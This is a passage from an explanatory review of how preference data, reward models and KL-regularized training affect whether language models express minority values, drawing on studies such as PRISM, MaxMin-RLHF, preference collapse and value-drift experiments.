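About 4% of answers would be traditional. The same calculation gives 8.5% for survival values. Sampling more answers would help only slowly, since it would take 23 answers per prompt for 60% of the sets to include a traditional one.

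Prompts differ, and a request for wedding advice probably gets traditional answers more often than a request for productivity tips. In the extreme case, 15% of the prompts would produce only traditional answers and the rest would produce none. The share per answer would then be 15%, and extra sampling would add nothing. The true share is therefore between about 4% and 15%.

The researchers found a fix that takes much less computation than sampling dozens of answers. They asked a single model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Increasing the randomness with which a model picks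 each word did not reliably have this effect, because the wording can change while the values stay the same.

The improvement also shows that the models could write traditional answers all along. What they lacked was any tendency to do so unprompted.

### Whether wider choices change what a model learns

Zhang and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, to test whether coverage matters for training. About 1,500 people had talked with language models about things that mattered to them and rated answers from 21 models. PRISM is a demanding test because its annotators are varied, its conversations concern values, and its answers come from many models.

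The researchers kept the opening prompts, using 5,463 for training, and made three versions of the dataset. One had four ordinary answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another had PRISM's original answers, and the third had four answers that Llama generated together when instructed to make them diverse. GPT-4o replaced the annotators and always chose the answer that best expressed one target value. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and DPO. Each figure shows how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model's answer expressed the target value more than the original model's answer did, so 50% means that training made no difference.

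| Target value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

With ordinary sampling, the model learned nothing about traditional values from a simulated annotator who cared only about them. Using 21 models instead of one helped a little, but asking one model for diversity helped far more.

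Gains were possible even for secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favored. If all four candidates are about equally secular, the value gap between them is close to zero, and choosing the most secular one conveys almost no information.

The pattern mostly held for a larger Llama model and for other training methods. But when the researchers put ten examples of preferred answers in the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt instead of training it, the diverse answers did worse than PRISM's originals at steering it toward survival values (43% against 49%).

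GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results. The researchers point out that the comparison between datasets is still fair because all three had the same judge, which seems right. But the 81% measures success at writing what GPT-4o regards as traditional. On hand-labeled pairs from PRISM, GPT-4o matched the labels 86% of the time for the traditional scale and 78% for the survival scale. Religious people with traditional values might not recognize those values in the answers it picked.

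### The dataset that followed

Zhang and colleagues then used diverse sampling to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons. About two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three diverse answers and one default answer. In later turns, all four were diverse.

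Other features of the design make minority preferences easier to study. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same prompt instead of inferring it from answers to different ones. Annotators also gave written reasons for their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

The annotators are less representative than the people in the survey. They needed some English because the instructions were in English. In India, 69% were men, and over 80% had at least finished a post-secondary course. The researchers ran another round of recruitment to correct such skews and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

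The choice of topics may matter more. The researchers wrote some of the prompts in advance with Llama's help, and told it to avoid politics, human rights, hate speech and mental health, among other subjects. Justice and rights, the rarest category in the audit by Obi and colleagues, would most naturally come up in discussions of these topics. Annotators could raise the topics in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss work, religion, family or politics. Still, the part of the dataset where many people judge the same prompt probably contains little about justice.

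### Whether the choices express stable values

All of this assumes that people's answers reveal preferences they actually have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that this is always true. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on matters they had never thought about, or changed their answers when the wording changed.

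PRISM includes 683 cases in which the same person rated nearly identical exchanges twice. In 136 of them (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

That example isn't about values. Of the 44 conflicting ratings of the same exchange, 18 concerned greetings, thanks and the like, and only four concerned contested moral or political questions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference. They did so largely because the content gave no plausible basis for one, so it is unsurprising that they classified greetings this way and not moral questions. These cases therefore don't show that people's views on religion or family are equally unstable.

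In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a rewording of it 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each type of harm:

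$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within that type of harm}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings drawn at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that someone gives similar ratings to prompts of the same type. People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers report that when they filtered out the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

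The 18.6% figure may combine two results from their appendix. They simulated panels of five raters and compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from one half. Using only the more consistent half flipped 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together, those 28 prompts would be 18.6% of a set of about 150. If the figure was calculated this way, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of prompts.

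The ratio can also count good judgment as inconsistency. PluriHarms includes a question about the most common degrees among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and another about the personal details that a named school keeps on its pupils. Both arguably concern privacy. Someone who rates the first as harmless and the second as troubling will have a higher variance within that type than someone who objects to anything resembling a privacy question. So the finding that consistent raters are stricter may partly mean that people who judge by topic are stricter than people who judge case by case.

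Whichever reading is correct, removing "unreliable" annotators from PluriHarms to reduce noise would also remove many of the more permissive people, and the remaining data would underrepresent their view of harm. A developer may not notice this. Demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a check on the annotators' age, gender or politics would probably miss the change. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering makes reward models better or worse.

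Each participant in the 15,000-person survey chose once per prompt. Repeating a few prompts a week later would have shown how much of the spread in scores came from lasting differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a regular annotation project would add about 5% to the cost.

### What values models express in use

Another approach is to study what finished models write instead of what people prefer. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic started with 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude during one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgment and not just facts, and had Claude identify the values expressed in its side of each conversation. This produced a list of 3,307 values.

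The most common values were helpfulness (23% of the conversations), professionalism (23%), transparency (17%), clarity (17%) and thoroughness (14%). Three-quarters of the values on the list each appeared less than 0.04% of the time, which would be at most about 120 conversations. Filial piety, or duty to parents, is one of these rare values.

A low count for filial piety doesn't show that Claude neglects it, because few people ask an assistant about their parents, while many ask it to improve a cover letter. Testing for neglect would require measuring how often the value appears in answers to questions that involve it, rather than across all conversations. The number of rare values also depends on the labels, since Huang and colleagues counted "patient autonomy", "learner autonomy" and "team autonomy" separately.

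The values Claude expressed varied with the task. When people asked for relationship advice, it brought up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" far more often than it did elsewhere. Claude supported the values users expressed in 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5%. In about a fifth of the supportive exchanges, it expressed the same value as the user. Claude may therefore discuss duty with a user who mentions duty to family, but it falls back on its default values when a user mentions none.

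Huang and colleagues used Claude to label values in their study of Claude, and they warn that it may be inclined to see helpfulness. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked, but it is easier to confirm that a listed value is present than to notice one missing from the list.

### When values conflict

Real conversations and most alignment datasets seldom force a choice between values. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictScope, a tool for creating cases that do. (A different team tested the 66 values from Anthropic's constitution.) Given a list of values, ConflictScope generates scenarios in which two of them conflict, presents each scenario to a model as a user's request, and ranks the values by which ones the model's answers favor.

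The ranking depended on the form of the question. Models gave more weight to protective values such as harmlessness in multiple-choice tests, but shifted toward personal values such as the user's autonomy when they wrote free answers to a simulated user. Developers who rely on a questionnaire may therefore overestimate how protective a model is in conversation, and may add examples of autonomy to correct a shortage that appears only in the questionnaire.

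*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports a related shift in ten models. The models put more weight on abstract, society-wide concerns when answering a standard values questionnaire than when choosing in concrete conflicts, where they gave more weight to personal agency, the welfare of people close by and established practices. The survey found that models seldom write traditional answers unprompted. Perhaps they give custom some weight when a scenario involves it but rarely bring it up themselves.

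Instructions can change these priorities without new training data. When Liu, Ghate and colleagues put a detailed ordering of values into the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), the models' alignment with a target ranking improved by 14%. So at least some apparently missing values reflect a default that instructions can partly override.

### Animals

Concern for animals is a useful test case because models can clearly recognize it. For *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help write 1,003 speciesist statements. Speciesist attitudes discount animals' interests because of their species. In a typical statement, someone praises a new jacket of genuine pig skin. The researchers asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements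 speciesist and 34% wrong.

The models condemned fur most often (49%) and meat least often (28%), a pattern similar to Western opinion. When asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal, four models elaborated in a neutral or approving way 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins.

Whether this makes animal welfare an underrepresented value depends on the baseline. By the standard of someone who thinks factory farming is a moral catastrophe, 34% is far too low. By the standard of public opinion it might even be high, since most people eat meat and wear leather. Jotautaitė and colleagues did not put the 1,003 statements to a human sample, but they did give models three psychological tests that people had already taken, and the results point in different directions:

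- On a scale of agreement with speciesist claims, where 7 is the most speciesist, American adults averaged about 3.6 and the seven models ranged from 1.8 to 3.3.
- When one of two sinking boats could be saved, the models nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. Adults favored humans less strongly, and children much less.
- When a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities both needed the only dose of a medicine, the models were indifferent. People favored the human.

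The researchers' tentative explanation is that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. If so, adding examples of the view that animals matter might not change their choice between the boats, because the disagreement is about how much different minds count.

### Several causes could produce the same pattern

None of these studies shows that an imbalance in alignment data caused the models' leanings. Jotautaitė and colleagues attribute them to human text full of speciesist assumptions and to training on human-centered preferences, but they say this explanation is speculation. A company could also have decided that an assistant shouldn't moralize about what people eat, which would lower the rate of condemnation even if the alignment data contained plenty about animals.

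The survey's result in Hindi also has more than one possible explanation. The Hindi text that models learned from in pretraining may contain more traditional values. Or most alignment data may be in English and shape Hindi answers less, which leaves pretraining with more influence. If the first explanation is right, a developer who wants more traditional answers in English should look at the pretraining text. If the second is right, the developer should look at the alignment data.

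Even when models perform worse on rarer groups, a lack of data about those groups may not be the reason. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of about four comments a given Reddit community would favor, after reading a profile of the community. The best of 17 models was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. Models may learn little about groups that write little, but the lower accuracy could also come from how the correct answers were determined, which was by votes. Small communities usually cast fewer votes, which makes the "correct" answer less certain, so even a model that understood a small community perfectly would score lower.

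The training tests on PRISM come closest to identifying a cause, because the researchers changed the candidate answers and kept the prompts, the simulated annotator and the training methods the same. They show that narrow candidate sets can stop a model from learning a value that the annotator holds. Finding out whether narrow candidate sets also explain the lean of the 21 models in the survey would take access to the data that their developers used. The tests also used a single simulated annotator, whereas real datasets combine the choices of people who disagree, so a minority can be outvoted even when every candidate set includes the answer they want.

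## What theory predicts for a minority preference

Standard training fits one reward model to everyone's choices, then optimizes the assistant against that model. A minority can lose influence at either step. Both steps are simple enough to work out by hand for two groups and two answers.

### Two groups, one reward model

Take the user whose father can't live alone, and let A be "take the job" and B be "stay near your father". Suppose 90% of raters belong to a group that picks A with probability 0.9, and the other 10% belong to a group that picks B with probability 0.9. A rater drawn at random then picks A with probability

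$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model reproduces this figure, so the learned difference $r(A)-r(B)$ is $\ln(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.52$. The majority's choices alone would have given 2.20, and the minority's −2.20. The pooled score is therefore somewhat too low for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority, and one cannot tell from it that a second group exists.

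*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same averaging happens with any number of groups. The paper also reports an experiment in which GPT-4 played two groups of raters with opposed preferences, in varying proportions. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the second group was outnumbered two to one, this fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, while accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%. Most of the drop had occurred by two to one, when the minority was still a third of the raters. That fits the two-group calculation, where the sign of the score depends only on which group is larger.

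### From a split vote to a single answer

Preference optimization then acts on the score. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the optimal policy gives the two answers the odds

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.82}{0.18}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model is neutral and $\beta = 1$, the assistant says A 82% of the time and B 18%. With the same raters and reward model but $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are raised to the tenth power, and A becomes about 3.8 million times as likely as B. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

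The minority's share of the data and the value of $\beta$ are thus separate causes of loss, and they interact. In this table, the starting model is neutral and only the size of the second group changes.

| Group preferring B | Pooled probability of A | B appears if β = 1 | B appears if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 18% | 0.00003% |
| 30% | 0.66 | 34% | 0.13% |
| 40% | 0.58 | 42% | 4% |
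| 45% | 0.54 | 46% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.46 | 54% | 83% |

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them from the minority, and trains with $\beta = 0.1$. Adding 5,000 synthetic comparisons that copy the minority's preferences raises its share to 40%, but B still appears only 4% of the time. Adding 10,000 instead raises the share to 55%, and B becomes the dominant response. A developer who saw almost no effect from the first batch might reasonably conclude that synthetic data don't work, even though the obstacle was $\beta$.

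The starting model is a third cause. With the 99 to 1 start from the earlier example, B appears about 0.2% of the time even at $\beta = 1$. Raising $\beta$ above 1 only pulls the assistant closer to that starting model, which is why *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) warns against increasing it freely. More SFT examples of B would address this cause directly.

The ratio of 3.8 million to 1 applies to the optimal policy, and real training usually stops well short of it. The scale of the scores also matters, because the formula depends only on $r/\beta$. If a reward model's score differences were ten times too small, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would restore the 82 to 18 split. However, the formula assumes that the model can reach the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it can't, a small $\beta$ can push it toward ever fewer acceptable answers, even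 if the optimal policy is varied.

### Preference collapse and the matching correction

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They mainly argue that this can happen even with a perfect reward model, so better preference data would not be enough to prevent it. The KL policy matches the raters' split only if $\beta = 1$ and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer.

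The starting models in their experiments were far from neutral. When they sampled two answers to a prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, the model usually gave one of them nearly all of the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens and so shrinks as the answer gets longer. If so, the imbalance is weaker evidence about values than it looks, because a model may give one long answer about duty a tiny probability and still express duty often in other words.

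Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y)$, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \log \pi(y)\bigr)$$

and the solution makes $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. In the example, that gives 82 to 18 whatever the starting model preferred. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. For the result to match people as well, the reward model must be right about them.

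The first attempt produced gibberish, including an answer that just repeated "thank". OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty (lower values generally indicate more natural text). Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model that wasn't trained on them doesn't reliably score them low enough. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the bonus only for answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest.

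They report that this version brought the models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences. The two figures come from different settings, $\beta = 1$ for Llama and $\beta = 0.1$ for OPT. Across all the values of $\beta$ they tried, the best version reduced the mismatch by between 13% and 41%. The trained models also scored lower on entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, than models trained in the usual way, which is unexpected for a method meant to preserve variety. The target was a reward model trained on HH, so a closer match to it doesn't show whether the trained models reflect the preferences of a minority that the reward model had already misjudged.

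Slocum and colleagues reach a similar correction by splitting the KL penalty in two. One part, with weight $\alpha$, rewards variety, and the other, with weight $\beta$, keeps the model near its starting point. The odds become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \times \left(\frac{0.82}{0.18}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a starting model that favors A by 99 to 1 would end up giving B about 12% of the time. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method produced more varied answers than DPO at similar quality. But quality fell as $\alpha$ grew, and the best results came from values between the usual setting and full proportionality. Noisy ratings are one likely reason. Raters disagree on about 37% of HH pairs, and if much of that disagreement comes from carelessness, siding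 with the majority removes errors.

It isn't obvious that an assistant should match the raters' split. If each user gets one answer, always saying A gives 90% of people the answer their group prefers. Saying A 82% of the time and B 18% of the time lowers that to about 76%, because B is given at random and goes mostly to people who prefer A. Minority users still get A 82% of the time. Both groups would probably be better served by an answer that explains both considerations, or one that depends on what the user has said about their family. Matching the split makes more sense as a way to keep the minority's answer available in the model, so that a later prompt or further training can bring it out.

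### More than two answers

With three or more answers, pooled scores can be less intuitive. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

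Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% prefer B to A. If we then add answer C, "give up the job and move in with your father", the 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: stay near him | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
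| C: move in with him | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although most raters still prefer A to B and no rater's preferences have changed. A generator that adds extreme versions of a value to the candidate sets could therefore raise the score of the moderate version. Raters can also game the rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, A would win again.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head. It also says the comparison with voting is limited because elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless variations and itself changes as the data come in.

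Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned with how strong preferences are. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but a few lose information they need to afford college. The learned ranking matches average benefit if disagreement is random in the same way for every answer, but disagreement about values rarely is. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, so adding synthetic comparisons in the same format can't supply the missing information.

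*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, if every group prefers one answer to another, the pooled reward model does too. So pooling is much less likely to lose a widely shared value, such as avoiding serious harm, than one that divides people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on HH, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they mixed the two without labels. Developers can thus use the method to detect when raters are applying different standards. Ranking answers by the low end of their range also made the reward model safer. It ranked the harmful answer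 higher for 13% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. This second use is less promising for a minority value, because it penalizes any answer that people disagree about and may favor a bland one that no group much likes.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility an alignment method can lose. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the method achieves in the worst case. Each rater chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness $s$, where a higher $s$ means that choices follow the rater's utilities more reliably. (They write it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If each rater supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about $s/2$. For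 standard RLHF it is at least about $s$, and it can grow exponentially in $s$ when the model must stay near its starting point.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps to about $s/2$. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes. This does not protect minorities as such. If A and B were the only answers and nothing limited how far the model could move from its starting point, the method would always choose A.

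Their result also complicates the case for diverse candidate sets. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion cannot be bounded in terms of $s$ alone. Asking one model to write several contrasting answers at once, which worked well in the experiments on PRISM, produces dependent pairs. This worst-case result doesn't show that the practice is harmful, but it is a reason to check what the reward model learns from such pairs.

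### Optimizing for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF method uses several reward models instead of one. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During preference optimization, it finds the group whose reward model gives the assistant the lowest average score, updates the assistant to raise that score, and repeats the process.

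In the example with A and B, the two groups have equal and opposite scores, so the worst-off group does best when the assistant gives each answer half the time. This holds whether the minority is 10% of raters or 1%. The rule will appeal to people who want every group to count equally, but it would give a small group with cruel preferences the same protection.

Identifying the worst-off group is also difficult. Adding 3 to all of the minority's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged, but it would make the majority look worse off, and the assistant would switch to always saying A. The method needs a common scale for the groups' scores, which the comparisons don't provide.

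In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test with the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, GPT-4 judged the answers by each group's preferences. Across three pairs of groups, the MaxMin model beat the original model 56% to 60% of the time by the second group's standards. Models trained with one reward model on data split ten to one between the groups did so about 45% of the time.

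That comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the simulated raters seem to have been split evenly between the groups. The advantage shrinks to 2 to 8 percentage points against a single reward model trained on evenly split data, on only 50 prompts. An even split also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is learning a small group's preferences from the few comparisons it supplies.

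### When the minority is very small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the movie review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups fared about equally well. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone, and the error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If there are 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 100 of them, so its error bound is about ten times what it would be with the full dataset.

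By this reasoning, the 20% figure can't be a general threshold. One percent of ten million comparisons is 100,000, while 20% of 10,000 is only 2,000. How well a group's preferences can be learned depends mainly on how many comparisons the group supplies and how varied they are, though its share matters when a single reward model is trained on everyone's comparisons together.

Their alternative assumes that groups differ mostly in how they weigh the same few traits. People who disagree about the job abroad may all value honesty and kindness, for example. The method learns a set of $K$ shared traits from everyone's comparisons, as the columns of a matrix $B$, and gives each group $u$ its own weights $w_u$, which sum to 1. The group's reward for an answer is then

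$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u \rangle$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers by which a language model represents the prompt and answer. Preference optimization still favors the worst-off group. The analysis assumes that rewards have this linear form and that the developer knows each rater's group or can work it out beforehand.

Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, even for the smallest group. That seems too optimistic, because everyone's data can help identify the traits, but only the minority's own comparisons show how it weighs them. If a group had no comparisons, the data would be consistent with any weights for it.

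They tested the method on movie reviews and grade-school math problems. For reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted a mix of brevity and positive sentiment. For math, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. Both groups also gave some weight to correctness in math. The table shows the average score by the minority's standards. Training on the true preferences gave scores of 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for math.

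| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: shared traits | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better than sharing with minorities of 15% and 20%, perhaps because the group had enough data of its own and the shared traits only constrained it. MaxMin-RLHF also did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. More data shouldn't cause that, so variation between training runs may explain some of these differences.

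The groups were simulated with scoring formulas and designed to share a trait, and the assistants were small (GPT-2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter model). Brevity and guiding questions are matters of style, but a religious minority's idea of duty may not be a new weighting of traits the majority recognizes. If it isn't, comparisons from the majority won't help a model learn it, and the developer will need examples from people who hold the value or from a generator that can represent it accurately.

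## How the mix of training data shapes a model's values in experiments

According to the theory, a developer can change three things: how much of the data expresses a value, how strong preference optimization is, and how likely the model was to express the value beforehand. Experiments that train the same model on different data show how much each matters in practice. In small open models, the example answers in SFT set most stances on contested topics, and the usual preference data then changed those stances much less.

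### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues followed four models through training (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion). They used GPT-4o to rephrase prompts from PRISM participants as questions, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion and family. At regular points in training, each model answered all 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The researchers averaged these estimates over each topic's 250 answers to get a profile, such as 30% support, 60% neutral and 10% oppose. A "value drift" is the change in one of these shares between two points in training.

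GPT-4o's labels seem fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with its label on 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers.

The SFT experiments used either WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. (Obi and colleagues audited a later version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4.) WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 percentage point and the supportive share by 15.

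The datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. GPT-4o labeled 72% of WildChat's conversations about immigration neutral and 67% of Alpaca's supportive. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these models picked up views on immigration from data that nobody had chosen to shape those views.

However, the "neutral" label covers both refusals and balanced discussions. An answer that weighs a job abroad against a father's needs would count as neutral, and so would one that declines to give an opinion. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If the sample is typical, about 45% of all on-topic conversations were refusals and 27% were balanced discussions.

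WildChat also has more than five times as many training examples as Alpaca, and they cover different subjects and come from a different model. The comparison shows that the choice of SFT data matters, but not how large a share of the examples must express a value before the model adopts it. To find that out, researchers would have to vary the share of examples expressing one stance within a single dataset, for example from 5% to 50%.

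### Why the usual preference data changed little

The researchers then trained these models on 60,908 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH and compared three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a KL penalty. DPO measures how far the model has moved from its SFT version on each answer. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) is similar, but it doesn't use the SFT version and compares the two answers' average log probability per token.

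Training on UltraFeedback with DPO changed no stance on abortion, immigration or climate action by more than 0.13, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift from all three methods as minimal, which is a little strong given the SimPO and PPO results.

They attribute the small changes to the small value gap in these datasets, since the two answers in most pairs had nearly identical stance profiles. A simplified reward model shows why the gap matters. Suppose the model describes each answer by a list of features $\phi(y)$, such as its length and how much it stresses family duty, and scores the answer by a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(y)$. With the Bradley-Terry loss, training on one pair changes the weights by

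$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-P)\,\bigl(\phi(y_{\text{chosen}})-\phi(y_{\text{rejected}})\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ is the probability that the model already gave to the recorded choice. If both answers stress family duty equally, that feature's difference is zero and its weight doesn't move, however many such pairs there are. If the chosen answer is longer, the weight on length grows. Real networks don't keep values in separate slots, so some change will leak across, but the main effect should be similar.

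### Pairs with opposite stances

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made preference data with a wide value gap. They took on-topic prompts from UltraFeedback and HH and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once as a strong supporter of some value and once as a strong opponent. They made two versions of the resulting 9,453 pairs, one with the supportive answers as the chosen ones and one with the opposing answers as the chosen ones.

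The table shows how far each method moved the smaller Llama and Qwen models toward the chosen stance after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the average of the results for the 11 topics.

| Method | Llama, support chosen | Llama, opposition chosen | Qwen, support chosen | Qwen, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

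On immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.53 in one version and its opposition by 0.46 in the other. (The paper's main text labels the 0.46 as support, but its full results list it under opposition.) These pairs had a far larger effect than UltraFeedback did, though there were fewer than a sixth as many of them.

The researchers conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already leans toward and moves it only partway toward others. This fits the results for Qwen but not Llama, which on average moved slightly further toward opposition than toward support. On abortion, the Llama model started out neutral at least 86% of the time, and DPO made it 0.84 more supportive or 0.90 more opposed depending only on which answers were marked as chosen. The conclusion fits SimPO better, since SimPO moved both models toward support but neither toward opposition.

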